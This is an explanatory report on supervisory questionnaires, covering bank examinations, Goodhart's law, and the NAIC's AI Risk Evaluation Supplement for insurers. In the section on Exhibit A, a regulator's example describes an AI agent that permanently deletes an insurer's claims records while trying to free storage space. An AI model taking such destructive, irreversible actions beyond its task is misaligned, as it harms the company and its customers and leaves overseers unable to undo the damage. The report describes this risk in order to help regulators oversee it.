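# What supervisory examination questionnaires can and cannot reveal about AI risk

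## What a supervisory questionnaire is and what it measures

A supervisory questionnaire is a standard set of questions that a public authority asks many firms to learn what risks they run and how they control them. Bank supervisors have used such forms for decades. Insurance regulators in the United States have now drawn up one about artificial intelligence, and AI developers answer comparable questions from governments and international bodies. The answers take little effort to collect and are fairly easy to compare. But the firms are describing themselves, so it is hard to know how much risk a good set of answers rules out.

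The questionnaire usually comes from a supervisor, a public body that continuously checks whether particular firms operate safely and within the law. Unlike an agency that only writes rules, a supervisor has staff who return to the same firms year after year, read their records and press for changes. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. It publishes the handbook its examiners use, so outsiders can follow the procedure step by step.

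### How an examination runs

An examination is a supervisor's formal review of one firm, using documents, interviews, file samples and tests. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018) describes how examiners prepare well before they visit a bank. They read what the agency already holds, including customer complaints, ask the bank's managers what has changed in staff and operations, and send a letter requesting information. They study the bank's response before the visit and divide up the work. The visit opens with an entrance meeting, where the examiner in charge explains the scope and who will do what.

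The OCC calls the next stage discovery. Examiners judge the bank's condition and how well its managers and directors understand its main risks. They also run enough tests to find out whether its audits and internal controls are reliable. (A control is any measure for preventing, detecting or limiting harm, such as testing a system before release.) The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, sends examiners on site for much the same reason, so that they can spot undue risks and weak risk management and work out the cause and severity of a bank's problems.

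Examiners discuss preliminary findings with managers as they go, partly to clear up misunderstandings. When they confirm a deficiency, they get the bank to commit to correcting it, and the bank writes a plan that must address the root cause. Serious cases can lead to enforcement action. To follow up, examiners check the bank's documents to confirm that managers completed the promised steps. A bank can pass this check and still have the problem, so examiners separately check that the correction is effective and will last.

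The OCC's *Internal Control Questionnaires and Verification Procedures* (2007) runs to almost 300 pages, arranged by line of business from credit cards to foreign exchange. For lending against a borrower's unpaid invoices, examiners ask whether the board has adopted written policies that define an acceptable invoice, and whether someone who does not handle cash reconciles the loan records with the general ledger at least once a month. Examiners use these questions only at some banks, typically because something already looks wrong. They decide to do so while planning the examination or after reading the first findings. If serious doubts remain after the bank answers, examiners move on to verification, in which they test whether the assets exist and whether the financial records are reliable.

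In a bank examination, examiners have a reason for using a questionnaire, and they test the answers afterward. A questionnaire mailed outside an examination may have no such reason or follow-up testing.

### Five kinds of question

Imagine a home insurer that uses an AI model to score claims for likely fraud. Its rules require a member of staff to review every claim the model marks before the company refuses to pay. A supervisor could put five kinds of question to this insurer, and each would get at something different. (The insurer and the questions are invented.)

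Questions about counts and inventories, such as "How many AI models do you use in handling claims, and who supplied each one?", measure the scale of a firm's AI use. A supervisor can compare the answers across firms and years, but they depend on what each firm counts as an AI model. An insurer that considers its fraud scorer ordinary statistical software can honestly leave it off the list.

A yes/no checklist is even quicker. For example, a supervisor might ask, "Does a member of staff review every marked claim before you refuse it?" The wording makes the right answer obvious, and the firm can't answer "usually". Some forms use grades instead of yes and no. These are self-assessments, in which a firm scores its own risks or controls against a given list.

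"Describe how you find out whether the model marks honest customers" calls for a narrative answer. Such answers can include details that a checklist would miss, and sometimes even a vague answer is informative. But a good writer can make a weak practice sound thorough, and comparing two hundred narratives takes more staff than most supervisors have.

When a supervisor requests documents, such as "Send the latest test report on the model and the minutes of the meeting that approved it", it gets material that the firm wrote earlier for another purpose, which is harder to tailor. This advantage shrinks once firms learn to expect the request and write their minutes with the supervisor in mind.

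The last kind is the attestation, a signed statement that an answer is true, such as "The chief risk officer certifies that the list of models above is complete." The signer or the firm is legally liable for the statement. An attestation adds no information about the model, but the liability may lead the chief risk officer to check the answer or ask lawyers to narrow its wording.

### From the risk to the supervisor's decision

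All five kinds produce written answers, which are one stage in a longer chain. The chain starts with the actual state of the system, such as how the fraud model treats claims this month. Next come what the firm knows about that state, what the firm writes, what the supervisor understands from it, and what the supervisor does. A questionnaire records only what the firm writes. Anything a supervisor concludes about the rest is inference, which can go wrong at every step.

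A firm's answers can become outdated after it submits them. If a supplier updates the fraud model in March, the form from January describes software the firm no longer uses. Even without an update, a model that was accurate in the autumn can start to fail when a bad storm brings in claims unlike those of the year before.

Outsiders have a harder time seeing what a firm doesn't know about its own model. If nobody has measured how often the model wrongly flags honest customers, the compliance officer can fill in the form truthfully without reporting anything useful. In a large company, the information may exist, but only with an engineer who never sees the form or a supplier that treats it as a trade secret.

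A firm's interest in looking good can make its written answers differ from what it knows. Some firms may lie, but it is probably more common for a firm to describe its policy accurately and leave out what it does in practice. Here, "answering to the form" means giving answers that satisfy the wording of a question without reducing the risk behind it.

An honest answer can still mislead an examiner. "Human review" might mean twenty minutes with the claim file or a single click, and an examiner who knows little about how claims departments use AI models may not think to ask which. Even a supervisor who understands the risk may do nothing about it because they lack the legal power or staff, or because another firm looks worse.

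The OCC's list of situations that call for verification matches this chain fairly closely, although the agency does not present it that way. The OCC tells examiners to verify when a bank's auditors are unaware of significant deficiencies or cannot explain them, which is a failure of the firm's own knowledge. The list also includes conduct that raises doubts about managers' integrity, which makes what the firm writes suspect; restricted access to records, which keeps the supervisor from understanding; and deficiencies that remain from previous examinations, which suggest that the supervisor's earlier action achieved little. In each case, more written questions would be a poor remedy because the same failure would affect the replies.

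### Controls on paper and controls in operation

Much of the trouble comes from the difference between a control that exists on paper and one that works. The imaginary insurer has a written rule that staff review every marked claim, a team of designated reviewers, and a log showing a completed review for each refusal. Suppose each reviewer gets 300 claims a day and has agreed with the model on every one since the spring. The control exists and staff carry it out daily, but it has not changed any of the model's decisions in that time.

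A paper control can also fail because staff skip the step when they are busy. Or they may follow the rule carefully and still miss the harm, because their screen shows the model's score but not the evidence they would need to disagree with it.

To find out, an examiner has to do more than read answers. They could draw fifty refused claims and recheck the files, or slip in claims known to be honest and count how many the reviewers save from refusal. The OCC does some testing of this kind routinely. Its examiners assess internal control in every supervisory cycle, and according to the OCC's *Internal Control* the assessment includes some verification or testing "when necessary". The agency also wants periodic tests of individual transactions, even in areas it regards as low-risk. Examiners who doubt the quality of an outside audit can do their own verification even if the auditor gave a clean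 opinion.

The questions differ in how directly they measure what an institution does. If it truthfully answers that its board has adopted a written policy, the examiner learns only that the policy was adopted. A question about whether someone independent of the cash desk reconciles the books every month concerns conduct, and an examiner can check the answer against last month's reconciliation.

### Terms for measuring risk and answers

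Inherent risk is the risk before controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose the fraud model, without human review, would make the insurer refuse 300 honest customers a year, and reviewers reverse 200 of those refusals. The inherent risk is 300 wrongful refusals and the residual risk is 100. If the reviewers approve every refusal without checking it, the residual risk is 300, whatever the firm writes on the form. Supervisors care most about residual risk, which is also the figure that depends most on the firm's opinion of its own controls.

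A materiality threshold is the size of effect below which a firm need not report a system or a loss. It keeps the supervisor from receiving more reports than it can review. However, a firm can split a large system into several small ones that each fall below the threshold, and firms may never report a harm that occurs in all of them but is small in each.

Validation here means testing whether the answers are true and whether they predict the outcomes the questionnaire is meant to warn of. (The OCC uses the word more narrowly, for its check that a correction works.) Answers can be true without predicting those outcomes. If every insurer in a state truthfully reports that it has a written AI policy, for example, the answers don't help distinguish safe insurers from dangerous ones.

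For prediction, the outcome of interest is usually an incident, which is an event in which an AI or computer system caused harm or came close to it. The exact definition depends on the scheme. Sensitivity is the share of firms with a later incident that the questionnaire flagged beforehand. Specificity is the share of firms without a later incident that it did not flag. A supervisor could reach perfect sensitivity by flagging every firm, but specificity would then be zero, so neither figure means much alone. The arithmetic is in the section on testing a questionnaire against incidents.

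### What happens when the answers matter

A question that separated careful firms from careless ones in its first year may stop doing so once the answers affect ratings, premiums or contracts. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. As Goodhart (2006) words it in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, a pattern observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's restatement.

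Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by targeting whichever measure of the money supply had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measure a country had chosen. Goodhart stated the law that year at a conference in Sydney, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976. In a later account of its origin, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. He also writes, though most retellings omit this, that an authority that has set a target wants to show that firms meet it, and may be lenient about manipulation so that it can claim success. Supervisors can therefore also have reasons to like good answers on a questionnaire.

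Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is broader. The more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to track. Campbell's clearest example was a teaching programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to gains in pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and it took an outside evaluator to expose them. Campbell thought such tests could be good indicators as long as teachers aimed at general competence. If the law holds for the fraud model, the insurer's answers about human review will become less reliable, and the claims department will put more effort into completing the review log and less into the reviews themselves.

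Campbell admitted that most of this evidence was anecdotal. Neither law is quantitative, so a supervisor cannot use either to predict how quickly a given question will become unreliable.

In *The Audit Society*, the British accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) applies the same suspicion to auditing. He argues that political demands for accountability led organisations to formalise their performance so that it could be audited, often with unintended consequences. Auditors can rarely watch the work, so they check the organisation's records and internal controls, and over time their attention shifts from the work to the paperwork. According to a summary of Power's research held by the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, value-for-money audits were meant to examine whether public policies were effective, but in practice tended to look at cost and countable outputs. Similarly,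 a supervisor who wants to know whether the insurer pays honest customers could end up counting models with a completed test report.

Answering a questionnaire may also improve how a firm manages its AI models. A firm that has to list its models must first find them, and some firms will discover models that nobody was looking after. Asking who is responsible for a fraud-scoring model may lead the firm to make someone responsible for it. The OCC plainly hoped for something like this. An archived page for its *Comptroller's Handbook* describes the compliance procedures as a tool for examiners and also as "a self-assessment tool for bankers". In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2021) describes how routinely leaving an audit trail shapes people's habits, and concludes that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may add to it. Power's argument is theoretical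 and the handbook page is a statement of purpose, so neither shows that firms improved.

If the effect is real, it complicates the measurement. Suppose a supervisor flags the insurer because of its answers, and the insurer, embarrassed, gives its reviewers more time and better evidence. If no incident follows, the firm counts as a false alarm and lowers the questionnaire's specificity, even though asking the question led to the improvement a supervisor would want.

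## The AI questionnaire of US insurance regulators

In the United States, each state licenses and examines the insurers that do business there. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model laws, handbooks and forms for them. The NAIC cannot require insurers to answer its questionnaire about artificial intelligence, but state insurance departments can require insurers to answer questions, so the questionnaire's legal force depends on the authority of the state that sends it.

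### From a bulletin to a questionnaire

The NAIC first addressed AI through general statements, issuing principles in 2020 and a model bulletin in 2023. A model bulletin is a template that a state insurance department can adapt and send to its insurers. This one sets out how existing insurance law applies when insurers use AI, and it introduced the "AIS Program", the NAIC's name for the controls and processes that an insurer adopts to use AI systems responsibly.

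In May 2025 the NAIC's working group on big data and AI asked whether the states needed uniform statutes as well, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Update on NAIC's Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025). By that summer the group was also drafting a questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Mayer Brown's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* lists the tool's aims, including judging how robust an insurer's AI controls are and identifying bad outcomes for consumers. The list also mentions high-risk systems, "as defined by the company".

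The group was discussing version 2.0 in November 2025 and planned to pilot a third version early the next year, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2025). *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton) reported from the December meeting that regulators were going ahead despite heavy criticism from trade groups, with ten insurers due to take part.

When the pilot started in March 2026, the form had reached version 4.0 and 12 states had joined: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The states were to meet monthly. By August they had been meeting nearly every week, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

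The 12 states ran the pilot in different ways. Some added the questions to an examination they had already planned, either a market conduct examination, which covers how an insurer treats its customers, or a financial one, which covers whether it can pay its claims. Others sent the form as an ad hoc questionnaire outside any examination, so only some insurers answered with examiners about to go through their files. Each state could also change or add questions. This variation makes the answers hard to pool, although researchers might one day use it as a natural experiment.

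By the summer the working group had renamed the form the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, because state examiners are meant to use it alongside their existing handbooks. Staff released version 5.0 at the end of August. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, 30 days of public comment would follow in September, then a version 6.0 with 14 days of comment, then a version 7.0 for regulators to consider adopting at their autumn meeting in November. No later text or report of a vote had come to light by 5 December 2026, so it is unclear whether they adopted it, and details of version 5.0 may since have changed.

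### The four exhibits

Version 5.0 has four parts, called exhibits, and a regulator can use any or all of them. The NAIC suggests starting with Exhibit A and deciding from the answers whether to go further.

Exhibit A is a grid with a row for each area of an insurer's business, such as marketing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure), ratemaking, claims, customer service, fraud and reinsurance. In each row, the insurer enters how many AI systems it uses and how many of them it introduced recently. It also enters how many of its AI models have "direct consumer impact" and how many have "material financial impact". The NAIC uses "model" for the component that learns from data and "system" for the larger whole that produces predictions, recommendations or text.

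Each of those two counts has three columns. One is for generalized linear models (GLMs), the statistical formulas insurers have long used to work out, for example, how a driver's age relates to the chance of an accident. Another combines generative models, which write text or make images, with agentic models, which carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot that drafts replies and an agent that pays claims therefore each add one to the same total. The last column is for everything else.

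At the working group's August meeting, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada explained why that difference matters. If a chatbot gives a customer false information, someone at the insurer can correct it. If an agent trying to free up storage space permanently deletes the company's claims records, the company may not recover. A regulator can't tell from Exhibit A which kind of system an insurer has unless the insurer says so in the column describing each use.

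The second half of Exhibit A is a request for documents. The insurer has to explain its materiality threshold if it set one, document how it assesses the risk of its AI systems, and supply a model inventory. The inventory lists each model's name, use, inherent risk level, and impact on consumers and on the insurer's finances.

In Exhibit B, regulators ask about the AIS Program, using either a narrative version or a checklist. In the narrative version, the insurer describes its governance, what it reports to the board, and whether someone independent of the developers tests its models. It also explains how it assesses the autonomy and reversibility of its AI systems. For systems with a direct consumer impact, it must say whether there is "a human in the loop", how it finds and resolves "any exceptions or errors", and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system.

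The first question on the checklist is whether the insurer has adopted a written AIS Program. Sixteen topics follow, including privacy, staff training, vendors and consumer complaints. For each, the insurer cites a document and page number or gives an explanation. None of the topics covers human review or how the insurer finds errors. The two versions are therefore poor substitutes for each other, and an insurer that receives only the checklist can complete it without mentioning either subject.

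Exhibit C has fifteen fields for each high-risk model in use. They include the model's version number, supplier, risk class, limitations, testing and "last date of model testing". The insurer also states whether the model automates a decision, augments one by suggesting an answer, or supports a person with information. The final field is for any actions regulators have taken against the insurer over the model, from informal agreements to fines.

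Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, with a last row for anything the regulator wants to add, and the insurer explains how its models use each type and where the data come from. Some types are unsurprising, such as weather and loss experience. Others, such as facial recognition, education level and social media, could let a model treat groups of customers unfairly while predicting losses well. "Age, Gender, Ethnicity/Race" is a single row, so the regulator has to read the insurer's description to find out which of these a model uses.

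Version 5.0 has no field for incidents. Regulators ask how the insurer finds errors, which is a question about procedure, and whether anyone has taken action against it, which depends on a regulator having already found out. An insurer that had problems with a model during the year could fix them privately and still complete the form fully and truthfully without mentioning them. It might mention them under testing or limitations, but the wording does not require this.

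### What the insurer decides for itself

The NAIC's instructions to Exhibit C let each insurer define high risk: "AI model risk criteria are set by the insurance company." This makes some sense, because a health insurer and a crop insurer face different dangers, and a single definition for both would probably be vague or wrong. But an insurer must fill in 15 fields for each model it classes as high risk, or 150 fields for ten models. A more cautious company therefore does more work and gives regulators more to ask about.

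The insurer may also set the materiality threshold. Regulators can specify a figure or accept the insurer's own if the insurer explains why it is appropriate. With the explanation, an examiner can at least see a strange choice and question it.

A harder problem is that the threshold is a sensible test of whether an insurer might fail but a much weaker test of harm to customers. The NAIC defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position would change. Suppose a large insurer reasonably sets its threshold at $50 million, and one of its models wrongly refuses 5,000 people $2,000 each. Those customers lose $10 million in total, which is below the threshold, and the insurer's finances look slightly better than they should.

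The columns for direct consumer impact are meant to identify such a model, and they have no dollar test of their own. But the instructions for Exhibit C make materiality "a consideration in determining the level of risk". The definition of inherent risk is also financial, covering economic loss and inaccurate financial reporting before controls are applied, and it does not mention harm to customers.

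Regulators want the insurer's risk assessment to show inherent risk explicitly, so an insurer should not be able to call a model low-risk because a person checks its output. However, the risk-class field in Exhibit C does not remind insurers of this. An insurer could enter a residual rating there, and the examiner might not notice without comparing it with the inventory.

Two of the other definitions also leave room for interpretation. An "Adverse Consumer Outcome" is a decision that harms a consumer "in a manner that violates those standards", meaning the insurance rules that the state enforces. An insurer that reports that a model could cause such an outcome is more or less admitting that using the model could break the law, and few compliance officers will want to put that in writing.

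Models that automate or augment decisions about consumers count as having a direct impact on them, while a tool that only supplies information counts as "support". For example, software that summarises a claim file for the adjuster deciding the claim suggests no decision, so the insurer can leave it out of the consumer columns. But if the summary omits the photograph that proves the damage, the customer may well lose the claim. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that companies already use AI for claim summaries, and included them among the uses where a reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the output.

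### One insurer fills in the form

A hypothetical insurer sells home and car policies in one state and uses three models. A generalized linear model (GLM) sets its car premiums. A vendor's chatbot answers customers' questions about what their policies cover. A triage model, built in-house, sorts 40,000 home claims a year into those that staff pay at once and those they investigate first.

Last spring, after a hailstorm, the triage model sent 1,200 legitimate claims to the investigators, and those customers waited an extra seven weeks for their money. The insurer noticed and retrained the model but told nobody outside the company, and no regulator took action.

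The insurer has estimated the most it could lose in a year from an error in each model. For the triage model, this is $900,000, nearly all from paying bad claims too quickly. The table shows two ways of completing the form for the same three models. In the first, the insurer uses a $500,000 threshold and reads the definitions broadly. In the second, it uses a $1 million threshold and reads them narrowly.

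| | Pricing model | Vendor's chatbot | Claims-triage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column in Exhibit A | GLM | Generative/agentic | Other AI/ML |
| Largest yearly loss to the insurer | $6 million | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Broad reading: direct consumer impact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad reading: material at $500,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Broad reading: risk class | High | Moderate | High |
| Broad reading: regulator gets Exhibit C | Yes | No | Yes |
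| Narrow reading: direct consumer impact | Yes | No | No |
| Narrow reading: material at $1 million | Yes | No | No |
| Narrow reading: risk class | High | Low | Moderate |
| Narrow reading: regulator gets Exhibit C | Yes | No | No |

Under the broad reading, the regulator learns of three models that affect consumers and two that matter financially. It also gets a page on the triage model, with the version number, the date of the last test and an account of how staff watch for declining accuracy. An examiner could base a decent line of questions on that page. But the hailstorm still doesn't appear in the answers. The insurer truthfully writes "none" under regulatory actions, and in the narrative version of Exhibit B it writes, also truthfully, that weekly monitoring finds errors and that staff correct them.

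Under the narrow reading, the triage model falls below the threshold. The insurer then classes it as moderate because its financial impact is low, so the regulator gets no Exhibit C for it. The insurer also argues that the model has no direct consumer impact because it only chooses which desk a claim goes to, and that the chatbot is merely support because it gives information and makes no decisions. An examiner might well reject both arguments, but would first have to notice them. Exhibit A now shows only one model with any impact, the pricing GLM, which is probably the one regulators understand best. The other two appear only as a "1" in the column for systems in use and a few words about their purpose.

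The insurer could go further and count the triage model as three models, one each for water, fire and hail claims. Its total would rise from three models to five, so it would look more open. But each of the three new models could cost the insurer only $300,000, which is below even the lower threshold.

A regulator that sets the threshold itself can stop the first of these moves and make insurers easier to compare. The fixed threshold would still reveal nothing about the 1,200 customers, because their seven-week wait cost the insurer almost nothing. The regulator's best chance of finding out about them is the model inventory, which lists the triage model by name. An examiner who reads "moderate" next to "decides which claims we investigate" can ask for Exhibit C anyway, but only if the regulator requested an inventory for claims. The NAIC tells regulators to cut the exhibits down when an examination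 has a limited scope, so a regulator looking into pricing might never request that inventory.

### What the pilot changed

Version 5.0 draws on states' experience, the first round of insurers' survey replies, and written comments. Insurers' answers on the form itself are confidential, so outsiders can judge the pilot only by how the questions changed.

In their summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, staff describe the inventory as the most notable addition. They explain that the earlier version only implied several requests, which they have now stated explicitly. The inventory improves on a count, which gives an examiner little to check. An examiner can compare the listed names with vendor contracts or complaint files and look for omissions.

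Staff also added the columns for document names and page numbers to the checklist, so that regulators can trace an answer to the document that supports it. An insurer with no written procedure now has to leave a blank or write an explanation, whereas a general assurance might have been enough before. But the insurer in the previous section, whose reviewers approved every refusal, could also have cited its written rule correctly.

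Other additions cover gaps in what regulators could learn. Staff added checklist questions about how the insurer chose its materiality threshold and how it oversees and tests vendor models, and a narrative question about how it makes sure it can explain what its models recommend. They also expanded the question on consumer impact with guidance on what the answer should include.

Some changes make it easier for regulators to stop partway through the form. Insurers in the pilot often received several exhibits at once, so staff added an example in which a regulator examining claims practices learns from Exhibit A that the insurer's AI use falls outside the examination. The regulator then returns to the ordinary handbook. The new columns for model types also help regulators decide whether to continue, since one who sees only GLMs may stop there. Stopping early saves effort, but it makes regulators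 rely more on Exhibit A, where the insurer has the most freedom to decide what to count.

In the August presentation, Imsirovic said that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice, and asked for evidence of events. According to Imsirovic, an insurer should be able to produce a case in which a person challenged an AI result, changed it or stopped the process. When monitoring finds that a model is getting worse, the insurer should be able to show that it moved a threshold, restricted the model or added human review. Imsirovic considers a dashboard that never leads to any change weak evidence. Regulators still do not request any such example in version 5.0, although an examiner could add the request in a single sentence.

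When Imsirovic asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. They mostly say this in conversation, with little documentation to support it. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such information, so this is one analyst's impression, but it suggests that insurers will give a stock reply to Exhibit B's question about human review unless examiners follow up.

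A model's risk can also change while its version number stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute raised frontier models' computing budget on simulated multi-step cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Performance rose by 59% without any retraining. An insurer that gives its chatbot more attempts, better tools or wider permissions may similarly make it riskier without changing its name.

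### Objections from insurers and consumer advocates

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93% of the life insurance industry's assets, has objected mainly to the burden of the form and the risk that answers will leak. In its December 2025 comments, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle, 2025), the ACLI accepted that regulators need to understand how insurers use AI, but asked for a streamlined tool that focused on outcomes and protected confidentiality.

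In July 2026, during the pilot, the council sent a longer letter, which the NAIC published along with version 5.0. The council asked regulators to drop Exhibit D, arguing that insurers must compile the data by hand and regulators gain little from it. If the exhibit stayed, the council wanted it limited to high-risk systems. Regulators kept the exhibit without that limit but removed one repetitive column.

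The council got more of what it wanted on the details. It had argued that insurers often cannot see or control the AI that independent sales agents use, and had asked for the "Producer Services" and "Legal/Compliance" rows to be removed. Version 5.0 has neither row. The catch-all row for other insurance practices now uses almost the wording the council proposed. Staff also added a definition of "AI Model", which the council had said was missing, and deleted a term that appeared only in the definitions.

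The biggest substantive disagreement was over GLMs. The council wanted regulators to leave them out of the exhibits, along with other models whose workings are easy to follow. It argued that insurers understand such models well and already govern them. It also cited an analysis by the European insurance authority, EIOPA, which found that the risks of GLMs come mainly from governance and business practices rather than from the type of model.

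In version 5.0, regulators instead describe GLMs as one kind of machine learning, note that these models can also discriminate unfairly, and count them in separate columns. In September, the Law360 article *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association was broadening the pilot's scope.

The regulators' argument seems stronger. If the danger of a GLM lies in how the insurer governs it, a questionnaire about governance is a reasonable way to examine that danger. Excluding GLMs would also have left the invented insurer's pricing model, the one with the most money at stake, off its form. The council's concern about duplication is fair where a state already reviews an insurer's rates. Version 5.0 partly addresses this by letting an insurer point to information it has already given to any state, which regulators may accept if it is still current.

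The council also asked for explicit confidentiality protections. The reply in version 5.0 is that each state will keep answers confidential under its own law, and that regulators should cite the relevant statutes when they send the questions. Protection therefore depends on the state and the authority it invokes, which is less reassuring for an insurer operating in all 50 states.

Compulsion and penalties are more delicate during a pilot, when regulators are still testing their questions. An insurer that answers a badly worded question frankly might trigger an investigation. The NAIC (2026) did not promise otherwise in its February 2026 pilot plan, and noted that the pilot did not prevent states from taking other regulatory action on AI.

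Mondaq's *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, written by insurers' lawyers, advises companies to treat a request both as a chance to shape the rules and as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence what regulators examine later. Insurers that follow this advice will have lawyers read every answer before it goes out. Regulators would probably have learned more about their questions if they had promised not to penalise anyone for answers given in the pilot. But such a promise might have protected an insurer that was breaking the law, and a state regulator would have trouble defending that to the insurer's customers.

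Five months before the pilot, Hilton (2025) reported in *Switching Sides* that consumer advocates had the opposite complaint. They considered the NAIC's work on AI "devoid of any guidance", and critics saw it as a sign of how close the association is to the industry. The criticism still partly applies to version 5.0, in which the NAIC states that its questions about an AIS Program are not meant to create new requirements. If an insurer reports that it has no procedure for tracking complaints about its AI, the regulator has to look to existing insurance law for a standard, because the form provides none.

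Advocates have had some influence on the questionnaire's text. A marked-up draft of the NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool* from early 2026 credits an edit to Wayne Turner of the National Health Law Program, which campaigns for the health rights of people on low incomes. But advocates are at a disadvantage in this debate because they can see only the blank questionnaire, while insurers know their own answers and regulators can read them.

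### California and Connecticut go further

Two of the pilot states have since started their own work. The California Department of Insurance has sent insurers a Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Survey, with answers due on 30 December 2026. It covers how insurers use and govern AI, the role of outside vendors and how AI has affected operations, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the results to decide whether consumers need more safeguards or insurers need more guidance.

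California is also holding a public online workshop on 15 December, open to consumers, researchers, technology developers and insurers. People who have had problems with an insurer's AI can report them there, so the department can hear about them directly rather than through the insurer's compliance office.

Connecticut's proposal would require insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions, Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. Both requirements concern conduct, and an examiner could check them without relying much on the insurer's own description. Regular testing should produce results that the examiner can ask to see, and the insurer can demonstrate a halt mechanism by stopping a system while the examiner watches.

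## A retired cybersecurity self-assessment for banks and the AI questions that followed

While insurance regulators were drafting their AI form in the summer of 2025, American bank regulators were about to retire the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool. Banks used this self-assessment, available since June 2015, to rate their exposure to cyberattacks and their defences against them. The regulators retired it in August 2025 and did not write a successor. When they turned to AI, their examiners started with open questions.

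### How a bank scored itself

The tool came from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal and state bank regulators agree on common standards and report forms. The council's members based it on a cybersecurity assessment they had piloted in 2014 to see how well community banks were prepared. A revised edition (FFIEC, 2017) had two parts, one for a bank's inherent risk and one for its "maturity", meaning how well developed its controls were. ISACA's *The US FFIEC's Cybersecurity Assessment Tool in Numbers* counts 39 questions in the first part and 494 statements in the second.

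To rate inherent risk, managers answered 39 questions by placing the bank on a five-step scale from "least" to "most". Many steps were defined by counts. For example, a bank with one to five unsecured outside connections was on the second step, and a bank with more than 25 was on the top step. Managers who were unsure which of two steps applied had to choose the higher one. The bank's overall profile was usually the step that had most of its answers, although managers could also consider whether one category was especially dangerous.

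The FFIEC's question about outdated systems counted ignorance as risk, which most questionnaires don't do. A bank that didn't know how many of its systems had passed the end of their supported life received the highest risk level. On the insurance regulators' AI form, by contrast, an insurer that has lost track of a model reports a lower count. But the FFIEC also counted the volume of attacks on a bank towards its inherent risk, so a bank that failed to notice attacks would report fewer of them and look safer.

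The second part covered five domains: oversight of cyber risk, threat intelligence, security controls, outside connections and vendors, and incident handling. In each domain, the FFIEC sorted its statements into five maturity levels: baseline, evolving, intermediate, advanced and innovative. To reach a level, a bank had to answer yes to every applicable statement in that level and in all the levels below it. The assessment gave no overall maturity score, so a bank finished with one risk profile and a separate maturity level for each domain.

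Suppose a bank puts 20 of its 39 answers on the middle step, which gives it a moderate risk profile. In the oversight domain, it meets every baseline and evolving statement except one: its managers don't give the board a written report on information security at least once a year. That statement belongs to the baseline level, so the bank has not reached even baseline. Once managers write the report and the board receives it, the bank jumps straight to evolving. If it had instead spent the year improving its staff training, its level would not have moved at all. (The bank is invented, but the statement about the report is real.)

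A good argument for such a strict rule is that attackers look for the weakest point, and an average would let a bank's strengths hide a missing basic control. But under the rule, any unmet statement held a bank back equally, whether it concerned paperwork or a defence that an attacker would encounter.

It also gave managers a strong reason to avoid answering no. Banks asked for another option, and the regulators agreed, according to a federal paperwork filing on omb.report. In the 2017 edition, managers could answer "yes with compensating controls" if the bank used some other measure that gave comparable protection. This was fairer to banks with unusual systems, but the managers themselves decided what was comparable. The FFIEC suggested but did not require that someone independent, such as the internal auditors, check the answers.

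### How a voluntary form became expected

Although the regulators always described the tool as voluntary, the FFIEC defined the baseline level as the minimum required by law and regulations or recommended by supervisory guidance. In an appendix, it matched the baseline statements to the handbook on bank technology, which sets out what regulators expect. A bank that answered no to a baseline statement was therefore recording a shortfall that an examiner could look up in the handbook. A bank could decline to fill in the form, but the expectations would still apply, and a completed copy was a convenient way to show that it met them.

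When the tool launched, the OCC (2015) described it as suitable for banks of all sizes, so small banks had little reason to think they were exempt.

When regulators withdrew the tool, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state agencies, said that banks still had to assess their cybersecurity. Its *FFIEC CAT Sunset Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) states that expectations for self-assessments "have not changed". A bank could choose which tool to use, but it was expected to use one. The Federal Reserve's *FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool Sunset Statement* (2024) is gentler, noting only that widely available tools can help banks in discussions with their supervisors. A cautious compliance officer would probably read both as advice to keep completing self-assessments.

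Opinions of the tool were mixed. The ISACA article praises it as repeatable, measurable and more comprehensive than the general frameworks it drew on. It also gives the usual argument for such scores, that one can manage only what one can measure. But according to the CSBS, some banks, particularly the larger ones, had long supplemented the tool with others, so they evidently thought its 494 statements were too few or not the right ones.

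### Why the regulators withdrew it

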